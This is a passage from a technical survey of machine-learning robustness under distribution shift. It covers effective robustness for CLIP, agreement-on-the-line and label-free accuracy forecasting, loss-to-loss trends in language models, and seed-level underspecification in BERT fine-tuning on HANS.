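ImageNet accuracy isn't really an ID accuracy for CLIP either. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show how much this matters in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. Plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models and looked more robust. But when they plotted the same OOD scores against accuracy on a test set of held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models lay mostly above the YFCC models.

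The reversal occurs because a model trained on YFCC is at a disadvantage on ImageNet's test photos, which resemble the other models' training data. Its ImageNet score understates its general ability, so the baseline predicts too low an accuracy for it under distribution shift, and its ρ comes out too high. Any choice of baseline test set inflates ρ in this way for models trained on different data.

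Shi and colleagues propose to predict OOD accuracy from both test sets at once. With x and y as the two ID accuracies, the baseline becomes a plane:

logit of expected OOD accuracy = a × logit(x) + b × logit(y) + c,

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), a scale much like the probit, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Effective robustness is still the actual OOD accuracy minus the expected one. To fit the plane, they trained models on each dataset alone and on mixtures of the two. The table shows average ρ over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

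| Comparison | Models trained on | ρ with one ID test set (points) | ρ with two ID test sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The ImageNet models have a negative ρ with one test set because the researchers fitted that baseline to all the models together, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either group's ρ alone. The gap shrinks from 11 points to almost nothing for LAION and ImageNet, and from 4.2 points to 0.7 for YFCC and ImageNet.

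The plane also predicts much better than the line did. In the LAION comparison, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on the sketches. An extra variable always improves a fit a little, but hardly by that much with 107 models. Shi and colleagues also tested the plane on models not used to fit it. For ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, average ρ fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Models made with WiSE-FT from LAION-trained networks kept 4.7 points of their 8.3-point advantage. The researchers hesitate to interpret that result because it is unclear what the training distribution of an averaged model is.

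They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers, but that conclusion depends on what the second test set controls for. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* estimates that renditions make up roughly 8% to 14% of a large LAION sample, so a test set drawn from LAION presumably contains some too. Accuracy on it would then partly measure how well a model classifies drawings, and adjusting for that ability would remove the advantage in question. The plane shows that CLIP's OOD accuracy is predictable from its training data. This doesn't mean the data were no help, since someone who needs to classify sketches still gains from a model that has seen them.

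The method also requires a test set for every training distribution, so it cannot be used on models whose training data is private, including the original CLIP. For those models, the only figure available is often the one based on a single test set, which probably overstates how differently the model generalises.

### Different data, or the same pipeline?

The zero-shot CLIP model in the table above scores 5.8 points higher on ImageNet-V2 than an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The two models come from different pipelines, one trained on web images and the other on ImageNet, so the gap between them isn't underspecification. It does contradict the broader claim that accuracy on one test set determines accuracy on another regardless of how the model was trained. The line describes models that share a training distribution, so engineers can't use it to predict OOD accuracy when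 they compare models with different training histories.

The comparison is indirect evidence about why ordinary models stay so close together. CLIP reached 77% on ImageNet in a different way from those models, so the task allows more than one way of reaching it. The narrow band of ImageNet-trained models must therefore come partly from what they share, most obviously their training photos. Andreassen and colleagues looked at the 4.8% of ImageNet test photos that no model in their standard collection classified correctly. A JFT-pretrained network at its peak ρ got 10% of them right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Both also violated Mania and Sra's assumption that models make similar mistakes.

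Fine-tuning can show underspecification in the strict sense, since the starting weights and the data can stay the same while an engineer varies something else. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP model on ImageNet for ten passes at two learning rates, 0.00003 and 0.000003. The two resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by up to 8 points under shift, which the paper connects with D'Amour and colleagues' findings. This spread is far wider than Jordan found between seeds on any natural shift, although a tenfold change in learning rate is also a bigger change than a new seed. The two models probably differ more under shift because pretraining gives CLIP abilities, such as recognising drawings, that ImageNet's test photos hardly require, so fine-tuning can preserve or erase them with little effect on the ID score.

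Some losses during fine-tuning are of a different kind. Increasing the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 raised accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 8 under shift. Five points is too large a difference to call the models equally good on ImageNet, so this case belongs with the falling trends, where optimizing the ID score itself lowers accuracy under shift.

A model can return to the line and still differ from standard models in which examples are hard for it. Andreassen and colleagues found that CLIP with its last layer fine-tuned on ImageNet had almost no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2. But the photos that were hard for it differed from those that were hard for the standard models, and this difference was larger than the differences among the standard models.

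## What does agreement between models add?

Two models with the same accuracy can be wrong about different inputs. The agreement between models f and g is the share of inputs x for which their predictions match, or f(x) = g(x). Computing it doesn't require labels, because it compares the models only with each other.

D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their 50 reseeded ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet test photos and 51% of the ObjectNet photos, although the networks' accuracies were nearly identical on each test set. The networks also shared many errors. Each mislabeled about 24% of the ImageNet photos, so a pair that disagreed on only 16% must have given the same wrong label to at least 8%.

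### Two lines that nearly coincide

Baek and colleagues compared ID and OOD agreement for pairs of neural networks, most of them from the collection that Miller and colleagues had trained. They plotted one point per pair on probit axes and found three regularities, which they call agreement-on-the-line:

- Where accuracy follows a tight line (an R² of at least 0.95), so does agreement.
- The two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
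- Where the trend in accuracy is weak (an R² of 0.75 or less), the trend in agreement is weak too.

| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Intercept, accuracy | Intercept, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
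| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

To test whether the slopes differ, Baek and colleagues refitted both lines to 1,000 random samples of ten models. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only on CIFAR-10.2, but samples of ten give wide intervals, so the test could easily miss a small difference. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts higher OOD accuracy than the accuracy line does on all six shifts where the fits are tight. The gap is 4.5 points on CIFAR-10.2 and between 0.8 and 1.8 points on the others, so forecasts based on agreement tend to be slightly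 too high.

Pairs of weak neural networks also lie on the agreement line, so its match with the accuracy line isn't limited to the trivial case where one model in each pair is perfect and agreement therefore equals accuracy. Other kinds of model mostly don't lie on the networks' agreement line. On the fog images, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers, kernel machines and linear models share the neural networks' accuracy line, but their agreement follows lines with a different slope and intercept.

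### Forecasting accuracy without labels

If the lines coincide, an engineer can find the accuracy line without labelling any new photos. The simpler of Baek and colleagues' two methods, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Measure the ID and OOD agreement of every pair of models and convert both to probits.
2. Fit a line to these points, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
3. Put each model's ID accuracy into the line to predict its OOD accuracy.

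Three invented models, A, B and C, have ID accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%. On the original data, A and B agree on 88% of photos, A and C on 84%, and B and C on 82%. On the new data, these rates fall to 81%, 75% and 74%. A line fitted to the probit-transformed agreement rates has a slope of 0.94 and an intercept of −0.24. Model A's ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28, which the line maps to 0.97, or a predicted OOD accuracy of 83.4%.

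The second method, ALine-D, also uses how each pair deviates from the line. Let P stand for a model's probit accuracy and Q for a pair's probit agreement. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, the intercept cancels out, and for every pair

average OOD P = OOD Q + a × (average ID P − ID Q).

Every term on the right can be measured without new labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, and least squares finds the OOD accuracies that best fit all the equations. The method needs at least three models for a unique solution.

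| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, ALine-S | OOD accuracy, ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 83.4% | 82.5% |
| B | 85% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| C | 80% | 71.1% | 70.6% |

On the new data, A and C agree less than the line predicts, while B agrees with each of them slightly more. ALine-D therefore raises the estimate for B and lowers the estimates for A and C. ALine-S can't make such adjustments. Whenever the slope is positive, it ranks models in the same order as ID accuracy, so it can estimate their accuracy on the new data but doesn't help choose between them.

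The next table compares average errors, in percentage points, with those of two rival methods. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID examples above it equals the model's ID accuracy, then uses the share of OOD examples above that threshold to estimate OOD accuracy. Plain agreement uses the OOD agreement between two models as the estimate.

| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Plain agreement |
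|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

Baek and colleagues say their estimates are off by 2 points or less where agreement-on-the-line holds, but the error was almost 4 points on CIFAR-10.2, where the slopes differ most. The advantage over ATC is small on most shifts with a tight line, but larger for weak models, whose accuracy ATC predicts badly. ALine-D also doesn't require a large collection of models. With only checkpoints from a single training run, its average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

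### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Plain agreement does poorly in that table, but it does better on ID data. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different seeds. Two networks that each have an error rate of ε can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 2ε of the test inputs, but the actual rate was close to ε. For ResNet-18s trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos, the average error was 33.7%, and disagreement was 30.7% when only the starting weights differed.

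Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the runs, taken as a group, are calibrated. The group's confidence in a class is the share of runs that predict it. If the group is calibrated, then among the photos that 70% of the runs call a cat, 70% show a cat. Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog. Two random runs disagree about such a photo with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. On the 70% of these photos that show cats, 30% of the runs are wrong, and on the 30% that show dogs, 70% are wrong. The average error rate is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%. The same argument works at every level of confidence.

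The equality holds on average across photos, not for each photo. On many photos the runs disagree more often than they err, on many others less often, and the differences cancel out.

Under distribution shift, the result needs calibration on the new data, which an engineer can check only with labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason, and Jiang and colleagues added the caveat to their final version. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration gets worse as the runs disagree more, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. On PACS, the disagreement between pretrained networks roughly equalled their error for most pairs of styles, but not from photos to cartoons or between photos and sketches in either direction. For D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s, the two differ even on ImageNet,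 where the error rate is 24% and the disagreement is 16%.

Agreement-on-the-line doesn't follow from this result. Jiang and colleagues' theorem covers repeated runs of one recipe, whereas Baek and colleagues also paired different architectures, and different checkpoints from the same run. For most of their pairs, agreement didn't equal average accuracy on either distribution. Their two lines imply something else:

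OOD gap = a × ID gap,

where each gap is average accuracy minus agreement, in probits. If agreement equals accuracy on the original data, it still does after the shift. But a pair with a large gap can lie on the agreement line just as well.

### Fine-tuned models that agree too much

The agreement line can match the accuracy line only if agreement between models falls as much as their accuracy does on the new data. Networks trained from scratch apparently differ enough for this to happen, but fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may not, because light fine-tuning barely changes the weights they share.

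*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) varied one thing at a time between fine-tuning runs: the random starting weights of the last layer (the head), the order of the training data, or which 10% of the data each run received. The image experiments trained only a new last layer on top of CLIP, while the text experiments fine-tuned all layers of small GPT-2 and OPT models. Only random heads reliably made the two lines match. When the data order or the data subset varied instead, the agreement line lay too close to the diagonal, so the models kept agreeing on new data even as they became less accurate.

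The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score. For example, an error of 10% on a true accuracy of 50% means the estimate is off by 5 percentage points. SQuAD-Shifts tests question answering on new kinds of text, and SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another.

| What differs between runs | CIFAR-10-C | SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon reviews | SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit | SNLI |
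|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Data order | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Data subset | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

Combining fine-tuned versions of different language models, including Llama, GPT-2 and OPT, also gave matching lines. With random heads and several base models, ALine-D's error was 3.61% on both the Amazon-review and Reddit question-answering shifts, while ATC's was 24.35% and 19.06%, respectively. The image results were more mixed, and on ImageNet-V2 ATC's error was 3.02% while ALine-D's was 8.44%. Saxena and colleagues excluded shifts where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, a filter an engineer could also apply because it needs no labels. The method failed for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

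How much models disagree depends on how engineers sample them from a pipeline, so low disagreement among runs that differ only in data order is weak evidence that the task has only one good solution.

### How similar the models have to be

In a 2025 paper on the theory, Baek and colleagues again analyze linear classifiers on data from two Gaussian clouds. If a shift changes only the scale of the data, every linear classifier lies exactly on the accuracy line. Agreement also depends on how similar the two classifiers are, which they measure by the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors, adjusted for the shape of the noise.

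The table applies their formula to pairs of classifiers that each have 90% ID accuracy, using the slope of 0.7 from the earlier Gaussian example. Every classifier therefore has 81.5% OOD accuracy.

| Cosine similarity | ID agreement | OOD agreement | OOD agreement if it followed the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 69.9% | 73.9% |
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| 0.9 | 93.8% | 90.5% | 85.9% |

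Only the middle pair is close to the accuracy line. The most similar pair agrees too often after the shift, much like Saxena and colleagues' fine-tuned models. All three pairs have the same two accuracies, yet their OOD disagreement ranges from 9.5% to 30.1%, so even a perfect accuracy line doesn't determine how much models disagree.

Agreement-on-the-line holds only when the similarity between classifiers falls within a certain range, which narrows as the shift grows. Baek and colleagues show that pairs of classifiers with weights partway between random and optimal tend to fall within this range, provided the task can be learned to high accuracy and the data vary in many directions. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, similarity differs widely from pair to pair and the agreement points scatter.

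*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyses random-feature models, measuring disagreement by the squared difference between two predictions. When the networks have more hidden units than training examples and there is no penalty on large weights, disagreement between networks with different random weights follows an exact line as their width changes. This line has the same slope as the line for squared error, but the intercepts can differ. For networks trained on the same data, the disagreement line passes through zero because extremely wide networks all make the same predictions, including the same mistakes.

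If the networks instead share their random weights and train on different data, the line disappears. Saxena and colleagues also failed to get a line by training on different data subsets in a similar setting, where every classifier used the same CLIP features.

### When the label-free check misleads

Baek and colleagues suggest using agreement to check whether accuracy-on-the-line holds. If the agreement points form a tight line, the engineer may trust the ID ranking and the forecast. But agreement doesn't depend on the correct answers, so it can't show when they change. If a new hospital swapped the labels "tumour" and "healthy", a model's accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%, while agreement between models would stay the same.

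Lee and colleagues found less extreme failures in experiments with random-feature models. On Camelyon17 and on foggy versions of Tiny ImageNet (a smaller relative of ImageNet), disagreement followed a line while error showed no clear trend. They attribute the mismatch to a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. In Baek and colleagues' experiments with deep networks, neither disagreement nor error followed a line closely on Camelyon17, so the check worked there. The risk of a false positive therefore depends on the models as well as the shift.

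The 2025 theory includes a guarantee against such false positives. If one classifier lies far from the accuracy line, some pair of classifiers must also lie off the agreement line, often by almost as much. However, the proof covers only the Gaussian setting and requires the collection to contain the best possible ID classifier. The same paper also reports errors in the opposite direction. For classifiers built on CLIP features and tested on photos with Gaussian noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy but only 0.78 for agreement, so an engineer who relied on agreement would distrust a fairly good accuracy line.

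*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test, comparing ten methods of forecasting OOD performance on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It scored each method by the rank correlation between its forecasts and the models' true accuracies. The agreement method's correlation exceeded 0.7 on 20 datasets, more than any other method's, but its failures were severe.

| Dataset | Shift | Rank correlation, agreement method |
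|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Re-created test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.991 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual poses and settings | 0.973 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years and other regions | 0.859 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New camera traps | 0.508 |
| CelebA | Blond men only | 0.162 |
| CheXpert | Ill women only | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | New hospital | −0.637 |

The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because on ImageNet-V2, ID accuracy alone would rank such a varied collection of models almost perfectly, and the ten methods don't include it as a baseline. The low correlations are also somewhat uncertain, since the CelebA test has only 180 photos and 30 models. But the correlation of −0.530 on 661 X-rays is unlikely to be due to chance.

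Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on subgroups to spurious features. In CelebA, models learn to recognise blond hair from photos in which most blond people are women, and they confidently label blond men as not blond. Suppose two models each mislabel 90% of the blond men. Each is right about only 10% of them, but the two can disagree about at most 20%, so using their agreement rate as the accuracy estimate would give at least 80%. To check that small groups weren't themselves the problem, Yu and colleagues also made separate forecasts for each class in PACS, which involved no such strong spurious feature. There, the agreement method's correlations were between 0.68 and 0.92.

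D'Amour and colleagues call it a structural failure when all the best-scoring models share a shortcut, such as relying on surgical ink. Disagreement between runs can show that a pipeline produces different solutions, but the runs won't disagree if they all learn the same bad one.

### What a regular rate leaves open

Agreement-on-the-line makes one more aspect of models' behaviour predictable, but it is weaker evidence against underspecification than it may seem, because on most of the shifts in the first table it predicts that models will disagree more after the shift. On Baek and colleagues' line for ImageNet-V2, a pair that disagrees on 16% of the original photos should disagree on about 24% of the new ones. An engineer can forecast that figure, and the two models' average accuracy, without knowing which photos are involved.

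Underspecification in the full sense requires systematic differences between models, so not all disagreement counts. Some photos are ambiguous, and Jordan's long training runs made nearly independent errors. Disagreement of that kind can occur at a very regular rate, but so can disagreement over a whole category. If one classifier misses every rhino and another misses an equal number of impala, they agree as often as they would if those errors were scattered at random.

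Where models disagree is partly predictable, though. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) describes a predictor, trained on ImageNet, that estimates how much models' internal representations of a photo will differ. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with the measured differences on photos with mild Gaussian noise, but only 0.39 at the most severe noise level. A tool like this could flag photos for a person to check, although it would be least reliable under the strongest shifts.

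Even random disagreement between models matters to someone whose treatment or loan depends on a single prediction. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) connects this disagreement with concerns about arbitrary decisions and procedural fairness, since another training run could have produced a different prediction for that person. Knowing that the two runs have the same average accuracy doesn't help the patient or the hospital.

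Ordinary training runs also don't show how much two equally good models could disagree. *ODD* (2025) searches for disagreement directly by training a second model, called a critic, to match the first on the original data and contradict it on the new data. It then uses the critic to calculate a lower bound on OOD accuracy. Where the old and new data overlap, the method encourages agreement so that the bound isn't needlessly pessimistic. If a critic matched a wildlife classifier on photos from the known cameras but contradicted it on half the photos from a new one, the labelled photos alone would give the ecologists no reason to trust one model over the other.

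## Does the trend hold for language models and for behaviour other than accuracy?

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, but researchers have found a similar trend in language models that answer questions. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) pairs Wikipedia passages with questions whose answers are phrases in those passages. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a correct answer.

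In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues built four new test sets for SQuAD by repeating its original procedure on new Wikipedia passages and three other kinds of text. They scored more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on these sets. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves as a human baseline.

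| New test set | Average drop, models (F1 points) | Drop, humans (F1 points) | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The slopes and R² values are for raw F1 scores. On the probit scale, R² for the Amazon reviews rises to 0.94. Six of the seven models in the paper's summary lose between 0.56 and 0.59 probit units on the reviews, although their SQuAD scores range from 77.2 to 94.9. The CIFAR-10 models showed the same kind of constant drop on re-created photos.

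The seventh model, XLNet, had the best SQuAD score, at 95.1, but scored only 81.7 on the Amazon reviews. It also lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times articles, even after the researchers standardised unusual characters in the text. A variant, XLNet-123, scored 94.9 on SQuAD and 85.7 on the Amazon reviews. The two models came from separate submissions, so we can't tell whether an arbitrary training choice caused the difference. Still, it shows that the top model on a leaderboard can be a four-point exception to a clear overall trend.

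People found the Amazon reviews hardly any harder than the new Wikipedia passages, so the questions themselves can't explain why models did so much worse. Miller, Krauth and colleagues also compared the types of answer, the sentence structure and the reasoning required, but none of these explained much of the drop.

### Models that never trained on SQuAD

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, using SQuAD as the ID test and 15 other datasets as OOD tests. Most of the models that the team fine-tuned on all of SQuAD followed one trend, whatever their architecture or size. Two training methods designed to improve robustness didn't move models off that trend, and neither did methods that update only a small share of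 the weights.

How the team adapted a model to the task mattered more:

- **Zero-shot models**, which receive only the passage and the question, were well above the fine-tuned trend.
- **In-context learning** puts one or four solved examples in the model's prompt and leaves its weights alone. These models were also well above the trend.
- **Few-shot fine-tuning** uses between 16 and 1,024 examples. Models that learned to write out the answer were above the trend, but models with a new output layer that marks the answer's position in the passage were close to it.

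The best fine-tuned and in-context models had similar OOD scores, though the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. In-context learning therefore gave more effective robustness without raising OOD scores. For GPT-style models, effective robustness fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024, much as it did when researchers fine-tuned CLIP.

The advantage of the zero-shot and in-context models may be overstated, as CLIP's was, because SQuAD isn't really an ID test for them. Awadalla and colleagues didn't use a second ID test to correct for this.

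Some of the 15 datasets also differ from the average trend. On SearchQA, which uses questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, models with higher SQuAD scores did only slightly better, and most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage. On DROP, which requires reasoning steps such as arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly only after they passed about 70 points on SQuAD.

### From one loss to another

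Language models first train on general text, and developers often track this pretraining by loss rather than accuracy. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, so lower is better. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can measure the loss on the correct answer alone.

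Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets, some of which were all code and others almost all English. A model's loss on new data followed its loss on its own kind of data closely:

new loss ≈ K × (original loss − E₀)^κ + E₁.

E₀ and E₁ are the lowest losses that a model trained on the original data could reach on each dataset, and K and κ are fitted constants. Subtracting E₀ and E₁ and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope κ, much as the probit transform straightens accuracy trends.

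Suppose E₀ is 2, E₁ is 1.5, K is 0.8 and κ is 1.5. Lowering the original loss from 3 to 2.5 lowers the new loss from 2.30 to 1.78, but lowering the original loss from 2.5 to 2 lowers the new loss by only another 0.28. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found such diminishing returns when they tested models trained on English text by measuring their loss on code. On many multiple-choice tests, κ was below 1, so the returns increased.

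These models all shared one architecture and one training recipe. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested what shifts the curve in *LLMs on the Line* by comparing more than 6,000 checkpoints of different models, changing one factor at a time where they could. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had only a small effect. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once, and the optimizer settings they tested made almost no difference.

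The next table compares Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design. Each model has about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. The losses are averages over five collections of general text and five multiple-choice tests.

| Pretraining data | Model | Loss on general text | Loss on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
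| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, but their test losses differ by 0.74. Switching between Llama and Mamba changes the test loss by at most 0.16, but that can still reverse a ranking. When both are trained on FineWeb-Edu, Llama has a lower loss than Mamba on general text but a higher loss on the tests. As with image classifiers, a precise trend across many models doesn't determine which of two similar models will do better.

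Some publicly available models also deviated from the expected curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, in which a model's input and output layers share weights, but they haven't tested this. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) finds another limit in chemistry, where pretraining loss falls steadily as models and datasets grow but in some settings fails to predict results on later tasks.

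A predictable loss doesn't guarantee predictable accuracy. One Mamba model's loss followed the curve on a set of hard science questions, but its accuracy never rose above chance. To answer correctly, a model must give the right option a higher probability than every wrong one. If the right option's probability rises from 5% to 10% while a wrong one's rises from 10% to 20%, the loss falls but the answer is still wrong.

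### Is there a single robustness score?

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether testing a model on one shifted dataset can show that it is robust in general. They studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one of two inference datasets, then tested checkpoints from each run on seven other datasets.

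OOD scores on different datasets tend to rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the team fitted a curve for each OOD test that predicts a checkpoint's score from its ID accuracy. A checkpoint's residual is its distance above or below that curve. If the curves predict 70% on one test and 60% on another, and a checkpoint scores 73% and 58%, its residuals are +3 and −2 points. The residual is a form of effective robustness, with the baseline fitted to one model's checkpoints instead of a large collection of models. The correlation between the residuals on two tests is their partial correlation.

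Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. Two tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations didn't become stronger in larger models.

We can see why this matters by supposing that each checkpoint did have a single robustness score, r. Its residual on test d would then be

residual = λ_d × r + noise,

where λ_d is how much robustness helps on that test. If robustness helped on every test, all the λ's would be positive, and so would all the partial correlations, apart from noise. If it helped on some tests and hurt on others, some correlations would be negative, but each pair of tests would keep the same sign from model to model. Signs that change with the model fit neither case. A developer would then have to say which shift a model is robust to.

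Noise may account for part of the result, though. All the OPT models scored between 46% and 51% on the PAWS dataset, where guessing gives 50%, so their residuals on it probably contain little information. Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, and the team used only three runs per setting. The finding is more convincing because it agrees with earlier ones. Jordan's image classifiers showed almost no relationship between accuracies on different shifts, and D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between language stress tests, except for some pairs designed to detect the same weakness.

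### A hundred copies of BERT

HANS, one of the seven OOD tests, had already revealed a clear example of underspecification. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large inference dataset. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

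All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of these examples.

HANS tests whether a model relies on shortcuts that usually work on MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

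| Type of example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five types | 5% | 55% | 28% |

The models' MNLI scores span only 0.05 probit units, while their scores on all five types together span 1.77. A line through those extremes would need a slope of about 35, whereas the slopes for re-created test sets are close to 1. By contrast, nearly every run failed on passive sentences, which looks like a structural failure because picking another seed wouldn't help.

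McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit MNLI equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a training run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the runs that do well on the word-overlap examples and the runs that do badly lie in separate regions of low loss, so the two groups differ in more than a few borderline answers.

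D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, pretraining it with five seeds and fine-tuning each version 20 times. Spearman's correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.27). As with the reseeded image classifiers, the wide spread is better evidence of underspecification than the low correlation.

Some language tasks show less variation between runs. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, six times on SQuAD and found negligible differences in average effective robustness. They may have found less variation because they used six runs rather than 100, and because averaging over 15 datasets can conceal differences on any one of them. Another possible reason is that HANS consists of sentences designed to defeat shortcuts, whereas most of the question-answering datasets use text that people wrote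 for other purposes.

Averaging would also hide much of the variation within HANS. The word-overlap examples above make up one of its six main categories. If all six count equally, a 50-point difference in this category changes the overall score by only about eight points.

### When the stress test doesn't measure accuracy

Accuracy-on-the-line makes no prediction about how much a model relies on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues measured this reliance with the same design of five pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning runs per seed.

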